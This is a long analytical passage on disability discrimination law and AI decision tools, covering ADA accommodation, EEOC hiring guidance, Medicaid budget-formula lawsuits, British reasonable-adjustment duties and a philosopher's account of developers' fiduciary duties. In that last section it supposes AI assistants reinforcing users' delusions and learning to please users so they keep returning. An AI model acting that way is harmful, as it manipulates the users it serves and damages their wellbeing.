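The ADA's screen-out rule covers tests and other selection criteria that deny someone an opportunity because of a disability. The applicant must show that the criterion excludes disabled people as a group, or just one disabled person, or that it tends to do so. Because the effect on one person is enough, she can bring a claim without comparing rates. To defend itself, the employer must show that the criterion, as applied, is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that no reasonable accommodation would enable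 the applicant to perform as required. A separate defense covers safety-based criteria.

In safety decisions, an individual assessment can draw on population evidence. An employer may reject someone as a direct threat to safety only after assessing that person's present ability to do the job safely. The regulation requires employers to consider how long the risk will last, how severe the harm could be, and how likely and imminent it is. For an applicant with epilepsy, a doctor might start with studies of how often seizures recur. But the doctor would also need to know when this applicant last had a seizure and whether her medicine works, and the employer would need to consider what could happen if she had a seizure while doing this job.

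### Casey Martin's golf cart

In *PGA Tour, Inc. v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an organization could refuse an accommodation without examining the person's circumstances. Casey Martin was a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder in his right leg. Walking a course caused him severe pain and put him at risk of a blood clot or a fracture. The PGA Tour required players to walk in the last stage of qualifying and in its main tournaments, and it refused to let him use a cart.

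The part of the ADA that governed the case requires businesses serving the public to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled people, unless the changes would fundamentally alter what they offer. The Tour argued that walking tests stamina and that fatigue can decide a tournament, so waiving the rule for anyone would fundamentally alter the competition. If so, it did not need to consider the condition of Martin's leg.

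The Court ruled for Martin, seven to two. It held that the ADA requires an "individualized inquiry" into whether a change is reasonable, whether this person needs it, and whether it would fundamentally alter the activity. The trial court had heard that walking a course, about five miles over five hours, uses roughly 500 calories, which suggested that walking contributes little to a golfer's fatigue. It had also found that even with a cart Martin had to walk more than a mile, and that coping with his disability tired him more than walking tired his competitors. The calorie figure, which was evidence about golfers in general, helped show that the walking rule was not essential to the game, but only the evidence about Martin could show that a cart would not give him an advantage.

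Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the rules of a sport are arbitrary and must be the same for everyone. He imagined parents asking a court to give their son four strikes in baseball because his attention deficit disorder made it harder to hit the ball. Employers can raise a similar objection about interviews. Asking everyone the same questions in the same way is one of the better protections against a biased interviewer, and each exception makes the results harder to compare.

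In employment, the usual answer is that an accommodation changes how an employer measures an ability but not how much of it the job requires. The EEOC wrote that an employer never has to lower its performance standards or remove an essential part of a job. An applicant who answers a knowledge test aloud because she can't use a keyboard still has to know the answers. Extra time is a harder case because the job may require speed.

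The majority in *Martin* acknowledged that individual inquiries impose an administrative burden but expected the Tour to receive only a handful of requests. A company that interviews 10,000 people may receive hundreds. That difference is serious in practice, but the ADA addresses it through the undue hardship defense, which requires the employer to show that the burden is significant.

### Tools that work for most people

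The EEOC's 2022 guidance on how the ADA applies to AI hiring tools discusses vendors who call a tool "bias-free" (question 10). This claim typically means that the vendor has taken steps against discrimination by race, sex, national origin, color or religion, such as evening out the groups' average results. The agency warned that doing the same for disability would not prevent the tool from screening out a particular disabled person, because "each disability is unique".

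Suppose autistic applicants average eight points less than others on a video interview, and the vendor adds eight points to each of their scores. The averages are now equal, but an autistic applicant who lost 30 points because the software misread her facial expressions is still 22 points short, and one who had no difficulty gains eight points he didn't need.

Vendors would also struggle to make this adjustment because they usually can't tell who has a disability. Employers generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before making a conditional job offer, although they may ask whether someone needs an accommodation for the hiring process. An employer may therefore be unable to calculate a failure rate for blind applicants but still be able to learn that Dana needs a page that works with her screen reader.

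In its eleventh answer, the EEOC discusses tools that a vendor has "validated", meaning that evidence meeting professional standards shows they accurately measure or predict a trait that matters for a job. The video game that rejects blind applicants with good memories could still pass a validation study. These studies often report a correlation between test scores and performance, and a small group may hardly affect it. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 among sighted applicants. The 2% of applicants who are blind have the same range of ability, but they all score two standard deviations below the sighted average because they can't see the game. The correlation for all applicants falls only to about 0.48.

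A test can also measure a trait correctly and still lead to the wrong conclusion about whether someone can do the job. In the EEOC's example, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder does badly on a test of ignoring distractions. The test may correctly predict that he would struggle in an ordinary office. But he may be entitled to a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, and could do the job well with either. The employer's past data may include no one who worked with such accommodations.

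Showing that a criterion is valid in general is therefore an incomplete defense. The employer must also justify the application of the criterion that the applicant is challenging and address whether accommodation is possible. The federal guidelines on validating selection tests cover discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not disability.

### Guidance withdrawn and guidance still posted

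The EEOC's document is no longer on its website. *EEOC Scrubs Info On LGBTQ Bias, AI, Diversity From Website* (Cullen, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the agency had recently taken down its material on AI discrimination. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) lists the May 2022 ADA guidance among the documents the agency removed. An "Artificial Intelligence and the ADA" page remained, but the National Law Review found that its link to the guidance led to an error message.

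Removing the guidance did not change the ADA. Federal laws still apply to AI, as the law firm Cooley pointed out in *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). The EEOC had described the document as an application of existing principles, without the force of law. Employers and applicants have lost an official explanation of the statute, and a court is less likely to give weight to one the agency has taken down.

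The Department of Justice's parallel guidance, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, was still on the government's ADA website in July 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. The department enforces the law against state and local government employers, while the EEOC covers private and federal ones. Its guidance includes an example almost identical to Dana's case. If a city's online interview program doesn't work with a blind applicant's screen reader, the city must provide a reasonable accommodation, such as an accessible version, unless that would cause undue hardship. The department also warns that a tool designed to avoid discriminating against blind applicants may still discriminate against people with autism or epilepsy.

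This guidance isn't legally binding either, and the department can withdraw it at any time. In 2025 it withdrew 11 other documents about businesses' duties under the ADA, according to Jackson Lewis' *DOJ Withdraws 11 Pieces of Americans With Disabilities Act Title III Guidance*.

The department tells employers to examine hiring technologies before use, and regularly during use, for signs that they screen out qualified disabled people. This gives employers a reason to collect aggregate evidence, which can reveal a barrier before anyone loses a job because of it. The evidence can also help an employer show that it took care, but the employer still has to accommodate Dana when she asks.

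### Where group rates are the proof

A disparate impact claim, by contrast, is about a group's results. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) traces the doctrine in employment law to *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), where the Supreme Court held that Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibited neutral requirements that disproportionately excluded racial minorities without sufficient justification. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

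The usual starting point has been the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. If one racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer selects 30% of white applicants and 21% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the employer may have to justify its procedure. The rule is only a guide, because a smaller gap can matter if the sample is large, and a larger gap can be due to chance if the sample is small.

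Applying the same test to disabled applicants would miss many screen-out claims. Suppose an interviewer recommends 30% of applicants who don't use screen readers and 50 of the 200 who do, or 25%. The ratio is 83%, above the threshold. If Dana is among the 150 it didn't recommend, and she lost her chance because the page froze, the ratio doesn't rebut her claim. An applicant whose combination of needs no other applicant shares is a group of one, so the group's selection rate can only be 0% or 100%.

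*Connecticut v. Teal*, the case about the supervisors' examination, shows that even disparate-impact law doesn't let an employer rely entirely on totals. Black candidates' pass rate on the examination was well below four-fifths of white candidates' rate, but the final promotions favored the Black candidates. Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies would usually take no action if the overall process had no adverse impact. The Court treated this as a policy about which cases agencies would bring, not as a defense for the employer. An agency can use aggregate results to decide where to look first without treating them as proof that an employer isn't liable to anyone.

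Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had confused the purpose of the law with a method of proof. He agreed that Title VII protects individuals, but argued that because a disparate-impact claim depends on how a group fared, an employer should be able to defend against it with the group's overall result. That argument is strong for disparate impact, but it doesn't carry over to accommodation, because a person who asks for a test she can take isn't relying on her group's results.

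The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to eliminate its use "to the maximum degree possible" and to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. The rule making this change also directs the Attorney General to seek similar changes at other agencies (McGuireWoods, 2025). A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private individuals from bringing disparate-impact suits under Title VI, so enforcement depended on federal agencies.

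In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines under Title VII were unconstitutional because they pressured employers into racial discrimination (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). The opinion leaves Title VII and earlier court decisions in place (Arnall Golden Gregory, *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*), so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves unless courts rule otherwise.

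Other agencies followed. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) describes a similar rollback in education. The EEOC has moved to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027.

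The ADA's accommodation duty rests on a separate provision that requires no comparison between groups. The constitutional argument against disparate impact is also mainly about race. Banks and colleagues trace it to the Supreme Court's view that the Constitution requires colorblindness, whereas an employer has to pay attention to a disability to accommodate it. The screen-out rule is somewhat more vulnerable, since one version of the claim concerns a criterion's effect on a class of disabled people, and agencies may pursue fewer such cases. Someone whom a test screened out individually doesn't need that version and can file a charge with the EEOC and later sue.

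The retreat may still hurt her indirectly, because group rates can help people discover that they have an individual claim, even when they don't need those rates to prove it. Seyfarth reports that the EEOC has eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists. An applicant who fails an AI interview may assume the fault was hers, and an investigator who compared everyone's results might be the first to notice that all 200 screen-reader users had failed.

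Under European law, a rate can also signal possible discrimination, but it does not settle whether a practice is illegal. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-designing for Compliance* that this judgment requires assessing all the relevant circumstances in each case. A court may find that an AI system discriminates even though it does well on a fairness metric. A system that disadvantages a group may also be lawful if its use has a legitimate aim and is proportionate.

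He and colleagues worked with a European job platform on a way to calculate group rates without showing employers anyone's sensitive data. Candidates would give the information to an independent third party only after learning the result of their application, so they would feel less pressure to consent. This could make group comparisons more practical, but candidates may still decline, leaving small or unrepresentative samples.

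### Decisions about one patient's care

Some health insurance rules explicitly require decisions about an individual to be based on that individual's circumstances. Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. A federal rule that took effect for coverage in 2024 requires these plans to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether treatment is medically necessary. The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that an algorithm that decided coverage from a larger dataset instead of this information would not comply.

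The agency gave the example of care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Software may help predict how long a patient will need to stay, but a plan can't end payment based on that prediction alone. Suppose patients recovering from a certain operation stay an average of 16 days. The figure is useful for planning and may be a reason to examine a patient on day 16. If she still can't stand without help, she needs more care even if most patients have gone home by then.

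California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, applies a similar rule to software that health plans and insurers use to assess whether care is medically necessary. The software must base its determination on the patient's clinical history, the circumstances the treating provider presents, and other relevant information in the record, as applicable. It must not rely "solely on a group dataset". Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

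The ban on relying "solely" on group data may exclude few predictive models, because nearly all of them combine patterns learned from other patients with some facts about the individual. A program that looked up the average stay for women of 80 with a broken hip would use three facts about the patient without examining how she was recovering. The requirement to consider her clinical history therefore matters more than the ban. The statute doesn't specify how much weight to give each item, which is sensible for medicine but leaves room for a superficial review.

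A patient's file can show whether a reviewer considered her circumstances. It might contain the notes he read, the questions he asked her doctor, and reasons that mention her condition. Aggregate evidence can sometimes show that no such review took place. If a log shows that a physician approved 1,000 denials at an average of two seconds each, he can't have read the files properly. But an average of ten minutes would not show that he read any particular file, since he might have spent an hour on some cases and seconds on the rest.

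SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically and revise it to improve accuracy and reliability. California law therefore requires both aggregate evidence about the software and individualized evidence about each decision, and insurers can't substitute one for the other.

### Duties to disabled people generally

British law gives population evidence a larger role than the ADA's accommodation rule does. The Equality Act 2010 requires reasonable adjustments where an organization's practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. For businesses that serve the public, the Act directs the duty at "disabled persons generally". Lawyers call this duty anticipatory because a business must consider likely barriers before a disabled customer arrives.

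A bank that introduces an AI telephone assistant should therefore consider in advance how people with speech impairments will use it. Tests with a varied group of disabled customers would be direct evidence that the bank had done so. Britain's equality regulator says in its code of practice that a business need not anticipate every individual's needs, but must think about the barriers facing people with different kinds of disability. The law therefore calls for evidence about groups for this part of the duty.

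The Act still ties liability to a person. An organization discriminates against a disabled person if it fails to comply with the duty "in relation to that person", and nobody can sue over the general failure alone. If the assistant fails most customers with a stammer, the bank planned poorly, but a customer with a stammer who got everything she needed from it would struggle to show that the bank had discriminated against her. Conversely, a bank that tested its assistant widely may learn that one customer needs a different channel, and it may then be reasonable to expect the bank to provide one.

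In employment, the duty instead concerns the particular applicant or employee. An employer does not owe this duty if it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the person was disabled and likely to be at a disadvantage. A company could therefore owe an anticipatory duty for the chatbot that serves its customers and an individual duty for the AI that interviews its applicants. A test that provides good evidence about the chatbot may not be enough for the AI interviewer.

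In *Tarbuck v Sainsbury's Supermarkets* (2006), a British appeal tribunal considering the earlier disability statute held that employers have no separate duty to consult. An employer that makes the right adjustment by luck has complied, and one that fails to make it can't use consultation as a defence. This brings the British employment duty closer to a duty of result, limited by what is reasonable. Consultation is still the best way to find out what someone needs, but a perfect record of consulting would not prove that the employer then made the right adjustments.

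### Duties that institutions discharge

A duty owed to each person can require action at the level of a whole population. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) argues that developers of AI assistants owe their users fiduciary duties, like those of a trustee managing someone else's money. Such duties arise when one party commits to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on that commitment. On Lange's account, a developer can commit to this by designing an assistant that offers advice or companionship and presents itself as acting for the user.

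Lange identifies duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Under the duty of care, a developer must act competently when a user's interests require it to act, and must learn enough to recognize when they do. A developer that could have detected a pattern of harm but didn't look has breached the duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

Some of these harms are hard to see in a single conversation. Over several months, an assistant may reinforce a user's delusions or encourage him to withdraw from his friends. The user may not notice the change because he reads one reply at a time, but the developer can find the pattern by analyzing many conversations. Lange therefore thinks developers should monitor harm across their users, set thresholds sensitive to gradual change, and write down what they will do when they find a problem. Independent reviewers should check those decisions,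 including any claim that better monitoring would cost too much.

A developer that read each conversation separately could miss what it owed the user to find out. This seriously challenges the view that a duty to an individual can be met only by looking at individuals one at a time. Lange compares the duties to the duty to promote a friend's good, which lasts as long as the friendship and which no single act fulfills.

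However, the monitoring mainly serves the duty to know. Suppose it shows that long late-night conversations are making some users' delusions worse. The developer may have met its duty to know, but it still has to respond in a way that protects the users at risk. A falling rate of harm would be evidence that the response works in general, but a user whose condition kept worsening after the developer had identified him could fairly ask what it had done in his case.

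Some fiduciary duties do not concern outcomes. In Lange's example, a trustee who invests a client's money in a business she profits from breaches the duty of loyalty even if the investment succeeds, because a conflict of interest influenced her decision. High satisfaction scores could not rule out a similar breach by a developer, and might even result from one if the assistant had learned to please users to keep them coming back. Lange recommends that developers keep records of why they made the decisions that affect users, so that outsiders can review them.

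Lange doesn't extend the argument to hiring. An employer's power over its staff isn't enough to make it a fiduciary, and Lange leaves employment and other settings in which people have little choice for later work. An applicant who talks to an AI interviewer once also relies on it much less than someone relies on an assistant they have confided in for a year. The employer's duty to accommodate the applicant comes from statute and applies however short their relationship is.

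## How disability cases about formulas, tests and accommodation were decided

An institution that makes thousands of decisions has good reason to use a formula, even where the law requires a decision about each person. US courts have dealt with such formulas mainly in cases about Medicaid, the federal and state health program for people with low incomes. States can use Medicaid to pay for home care for disabled people who would otherwise qualify for institutional care, and several have calculated each person's allowance from data about other recipients. DREDF's *How Automated Benefits Determinations Violate Disabled Peoples Constitutional Due Process Rights* (2021) describes a growing series of lawsuits over these systems. The formulas are much simpler than a language model, but a state can defend one in the same way, by saying that it works for most people.

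### Idaho's budget tool

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities took part in Idaho's home-care program. Sixteen of them sued on behalf of the rest after the state cut their budgets. According to the main ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016), an assessor visited each participant, spoke to a relative or guardian, and filled in a form about needs such as feeding, dressing and nursing. Software then converted the answers into a budget. For one plaintiff, K.C., it started with a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and adjusted the resulting $30,167.94 for her other answers. The cost of her care could not exceed the final amount.

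The state started with 3,512 participants' records when it built the tool, but so many contained errors or gaps that its statistical software could use only 733, about one in five. One record showed a budget of $24 million. The state replied that its final sample was still statistically significant, and that the average participant spent less than the tool authorized.

Judge Lynn Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 of the program's 3,600. The spending figure was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because participants generally couldn't spend more than their budgets. Average spending would have been below the average budget even if many participants had needed far more than they got.

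At one time, participants could ask a person to reconsider the budget set by the tool, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to ask, so this is not the tool's overall error rate. The state later abolished these reviews, and it never checked how many participants had insufficient budgets.

Winmill decided the case under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which prevents a state from taking away a person's property, including benefits she qualifies for, without fair procedures. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedures are to produce a mistake, how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. In *Mathews*, which was also about disability benefits, the Supreme Court wrote that the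 risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" should shape the procedures. An agency can therefore cite a low error rate as part of its defense.

Idaho had a high error rate and poor procedures for correcting mistakes. A participant who asked for more money had to show that her "health and safety" required it, but the state had never defined the phrase. If it refused, it didn't tell her why. A few points on the assessor's scoring booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, yet the state wouldn't let participants use the booklet at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* quotes Winmill's earlier finding that notices of budget cuts did not explain which factors had "actually affected each participant's budget".

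The judge ordered the state to define its standard, let participants who wanted to challenge their scores see the booklet, and make sure that each of them had a competent representative. He also ordered it to improve the tool and test it regularly, though he said he was "not requiring perfection". The remedy therefore included both better evidence about how the tool worked across the population and a better way for each person to challenge her own result.

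The 16 plaintiffs had also made individual claims, which bore much more directly on what the state owed each of them. They argued that the cuts violated the ADA by putting them at serious risk of ending up in an institution. Winmill refused to decide these claims for either side without a trial. The plaintiffs' conditions included severe epilepsy, muscular dystrophy and autism, and some needed help around the clock while others were fairly independent. Whether a cut endangered any one of them depended on what services that person would lose and what could replace them, so the error rate that helped the participants win on due process could not settle these claims.

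The class claims ended in a settlement. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court approved it in 2016 and required the state to develop a new system. Idaho still had no fair system in place, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. The ACLU of Idaho also reports a later ruling about an assessment tool the state was considering as a replacement. The tool's publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to see the manual, but a magistrate judge held that the state could not withhold it from people appealing their budgets.

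### Arkansas's tiers and West Virginia's secret formula

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas assessed each physically disabled person in the state's home-care program and used professional judgment to decide how many hours of help the state would pay for. The algorithm that replaced their judgment, described in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Kemp, 2017), used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person in one of 23 tiers, worth between 6 and 81 hours a week. A nurse who thought someone belonged in a different tier could not move them.

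Seven people sued after losing an average of 43% of their hours. One of them, Louella Jones, has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, and the state cut her help from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she went without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and that she had to stay in soiled clothing.

Across the whole program, the results looked balanced. By May 2016, the change had reduced hours for 47% of recipients and increased them for 43%. The algorithm also treated people who gave the same answers alike, which nurses might not do. This mattered to federal officials, who had approved the program on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. When the state's use of the algorithm ran into legal trouble, a federal official wrote that the Medicaid agency would not approve "a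 subjective methodology such as professional discretion", as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported. Consistency is a benefit, but it doesn't show that 19 hours was enough for Jones.

The courts did not rule on whether it was enough. Her evidence helped the plaintiffs get a temporary order, because they had to show that they would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. But the courts based their decisions on how the state had adopted the rule. Arkansas law required public notice of what a proposed rule would do. The state's notice had described a merger of two programs and a higher payment rate without mentioning the algorithm, and a letter to recipients had told them that their services would stay the same. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the temporary order in November 2017. In May 2018, the trial judge barred the state from using the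 algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule.

The state could comply without changing the algorithm, and within days it adopted an emergency rule that used the same method. The trial judge held the agency in contempt. In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt ruling because the judge's order had required only that the state adopt the rule properly, and the law allowed emergency rules. Chief Justice Kemp (2019), in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, dissented on this point, arguing that the agency had deliberately disobeyed the order.

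Recipients also told legislators that the algorithm had left them with too few hours. A subcommittee cleared the state's rules anyway, though its chairman conceded that this was "not the system we want", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The new rule ended the litigation over the old one. In *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Supreme Court of Arkansas dismissed the state's appeal as moot because the trial court had already lifted its injunction. The seven plaintiffs had won on a ground that left the state free to reuse the formula after giving proper notice.

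Recipients in West Virginia could not find out how the formula that set their budgets worked. A contractor, APS Healthcare, calculated budgets for a program with about 4,500 places for people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, and it treated its algorithm as a trade secret. *Michael T. v. Bowling*, a September 2016 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, recounts testimony that even the state official who ran the program did not know which variables the algorithm used or how it weighted them. Recipients got a letter that gave a dollar amount and no reasons.

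The state defended the budgets with standard assessment forms and a statistical analysis of the services similar people had used in 2010. But the exceptions it approved suggested that the budgets were often too low. In 2014, 1,962 people got approval to spend more than the algorithm allowed, equal to more than two in five of the program's places. The state then discovered that the program was over budget and took control of these approvals, and in 2015 only 466 people got one. The plaintiffs lost much of their support although their needs had not diminished.

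Judge Thomas Johnston ordered the state to restore the named plaintiffs' earlier budgets while the case continued. He thought they would probably win on due process because the algorithm had no "ascertainable standards". Nobody could show that a figure was wrong without knowing how the algorithm had reached it. Later that month he allowed the case to proceed on behalf of everyone whose budget the algorithm affected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*. The state replaced the algorithm, so he never gave a final judgment on it. He dismissed the case as moot in *T. et al v. Bowling et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia, 2018).

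The replacement was statistical too. Consultants analyzed what recipients had spent in 2016, and the state turned the results into a table with a base amount for each living arrangement and additions for certain behaviors and abilities. Johnston accepted it because recipients could see how the table applied to them, report mistakes, and ask for more than it allowed. He also checked the state's own worked example and found a mistake that no one could have caught in the secret algorithm. The state had used the wrong addition for behavior, so it calculated a budget of $47,087 to $53,035 instead of $48,406 to $54,354.

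These cases give only partial support to the view that population evidence can't show whether an institution has met its duty to one person. *K.W.* supports it best, since Winmill rejected a defense based on averages. But he also expected any tool to make some errors, and he might have upheld Idaho's with a similar error rate if participants had been able to get their budgets corrected. *Ledgerwood* offers little support because the state lost over a defective notice. None of these courts barred states from using group data to set one person's care, and Johnston approved a system that does. He and Winmill required that a recipient be able to find out how the state had reached her figure and challenge it.

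### Complaints about hiring software

Private employers don't have to provide constitutional due process, so someone who fails an AI interview must usually rely on discrimination law. The best-known disputes over hiring software have produced allegations and preliminary rulings about disability, and the stage each dispute reached matters as much as the applicants' claims.

The dispute most like Dana's began in March 2025, when the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue, a video interview platform. They represented D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning in her HireVue interview and Intuit refused. It later rejected her and advised her to practice "active listening". Both companies denied wrongdoing, and HireVue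 said that Intuit hadn't used its AI scoring for the interview.

The complaint asks Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC to investigate. It is not a finding that anything unlawful happened. Federal law requires the EEOC to keep such charges confidential, so the public may never learn the result if a charge doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

HireVue's reply matters much more to the claim that its scoring software misjudged D.K.'s speech than to the accommodation claim. If she needed captions to follow the questions and Intuit unreasonably refused them, the refusal could be unlawful even if a human rated every answer. The relevant evidence would be her request, Intuit's reply, and a record of what she could follow during the interview.

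The ACLU's complaint against Aon, a consulting firm that sells hiring tests, instead challenges a general claim. In May 2024, the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive marketing, to investigate Aon for advertising its assessments as "bias-free". It argued that one of them, a personality test, asks about traits closely linked to autism and mental health conditions. Aon responded that its tests follow legal and professional guidelines.

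This too was a request for an investigation, not a ruling. The commission can act against a company whose marketing misleads buyers, but it doesn't resolve individual disputes. The ACLU also filed discrimination charges for an autistic applicant who had taken Aon's tests, and that individual claim went to a different agency, the EEOC.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruiting software, and none of them hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court for discrimination based on race, age and disability (*Mobley v. Workday*). Workday argued that it was neither his prospective employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated the task of rejecting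 candidates to its software.

In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. They share the question of whether Workday's recommendations disadvantaged older applicants, and group rates are suitable evidence for answering it. The order did not cover disability. These preliminary rulings addressed who could sue and on what theory, and did not decide whether the software had discriminated against Mobley or anyone else.

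Many disabled applicants' accommodation claims would be harder to combine in this way, for the reason Winmill gave in Idaho. An applicant with depression might have needed more time, and one with a tremor might have needed a different way to enter answers. But if a page failed everyone who used a screen reader, their claims would be easier to combine because they would share a complaint.

### What employers' win rates leave out

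The results of lawsuits may not show how often employers breach their duties. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act: A Windfall for Defendants* (1999), Ruth Colker, a law professor at Ohio State University, found that employers had won more than 93% of the reported ADA employment cases that trial courts decided on the merits, and 84% of the cases that went to appeal.

Many of these employers won without having to show that they had treated anyone properly, because courts in the late 1990s and early 2000s read the ADA's definition of disability narrowly. In *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the Supreme Court held that two very nearsighted pilots were not disabled because glasses corrected their sight, so it never had to decide whether the airline's vision standard was justified. Congress broadened the definition in 2008.

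The change helped plaintiffs on the question of whether they had a disability. *An Empirical Examination of Case Outcomes Under the ADA Amendments Act* (Stephen Befort, 2013) compared rulings on summary judgment, where a judge decides an issue without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Employers won about 74% of the rulings on disability before the amendments and about 46% after. But their share of wins on whether the plaintiff was qualified for the job rose from under half to about 70%.

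Neither study shows how many of the original claims were sound, because most disputes never reach a reported decision. Suppose 1,000 people bring claims and half of the claims are sound. Employers settle 450 of the sound claims because they expect to lose them, and 100 of the unsound ones to save legal fees. The courts then decide the other 450 claims correctly. Employers win 400 of them, or 89%, even though half of the original claims were sound. Employers would also have won 89% if nobody had settled and only 111 of the 1,000 claims had been sound.

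Reported decisions are also a selective sample of cases. A judge who ends a case in the employer's favor usually writes an opinion. If the judge lets the case continue, the parties often settle, and the plaintiff isn't counted in the statistics as a winner even though the ruling helped them.

In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how predictable lawsuits are while they are still going on, using 835,190 filings and court orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 states. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%. At each filing, a statistical model estimated the probability of each outcome from the record so far. It used facts about the parties, the judge and the law firms, but its strongest evidence came from earlier cases with similar documents. The researchers tested the model on newer cases, with one forecast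 for each document.

The forecasts were right 61% of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability of more than 90%, it was right in 95% to 97% of cases. Once the researchers accounted for case length, longer records did not make the forecasts more certain. Employment is only one of the seven areas of law in the study, so the 61% figure is not specific to ADA claims. Still, the study suggests that the court record often leaves a lot of doubt about how an individual case will end, even when a model can compare that case with tens of thousands of others.

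Even a perfect forecast of a case's outcome would not show whether the claim was sound. Lera and colleagues count procedural dismissals as losses for the plaintiff, so a woman whose employer clearly owed her an accommodation would be counted as having lost if she filed too late. They also found that settlement was most common among cases of intermediate predictability, so the cases left for a court to decide are not a random sample. Neither the employer's high chance of winning nor a settlement offer shows whether it treated Dana properly.

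### The cost of asking

Colker has since criticized the ADA's reliance on individual cases as well as the results of those cases. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act's Unreasonable Focus on the Individual* (2022), she argued that this reliance itself burdens disabled people. Someone who needs a change has to disclose a disability, ask for the change, and perhaps supply medical evidence. If the employer refuses, she has to decide whether to challenge the refusal. The next applicant with the same need may have to repeat the process, because an arrangement made for one person doesn't necessarily remove the barrier.

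In the Idaho case, Penny Klossner, who helped participants plan their care, told the federal district court that none of her clients could have handled an appeal without help, and that most couldn't read the notice about their budget. An appeal took hours of gathering documents and finding witnesses, followed by a hearing of two to four hours. The state paid nobody specifically to do this work. People gain little from a right to an individual decision if they can't use it, and a more accurate formula would have spared many participants the need to appeal.

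The alternative is universal design, which means designing things from the start so that as many people as possible can use them without special arrangements. An employer that makes its interview page work with screen readers no longer needs to arrange 200 separate telephone interviews, and those applicants don't have to reveal that they are blind before the employer has assessed them. Aggregate evaluation suits this work because it can show which barriers affect the most people and whether repairs have worked.

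Universal design does not meet every need in an interview. No single format suits both blind and deaf applicants, and a choice of formats will cover only the needs that the designers thought of. The usual answer is to combine accessible design, which reduces how often people have to ask for changes, with accommodation for those who still need something else.

In *The A in DEIA*, Colker goes further and asks whether universal design should replace the "A", under which she includes accommodation, accessibility and affirmative action. She offers this as a question for debate and lists dangers to disabled people if the law stopped protecting the "A", including that employers might start firing people who ask for accommodations. Someone like Dana, who has a tremor as well as low vision, could lose in a less dramatic way. If the page worked for nearly everyone but not for her, and accommodation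 was no longer a right, her employer could say it had already done what the law required.

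## What average scores hide in tests of language models

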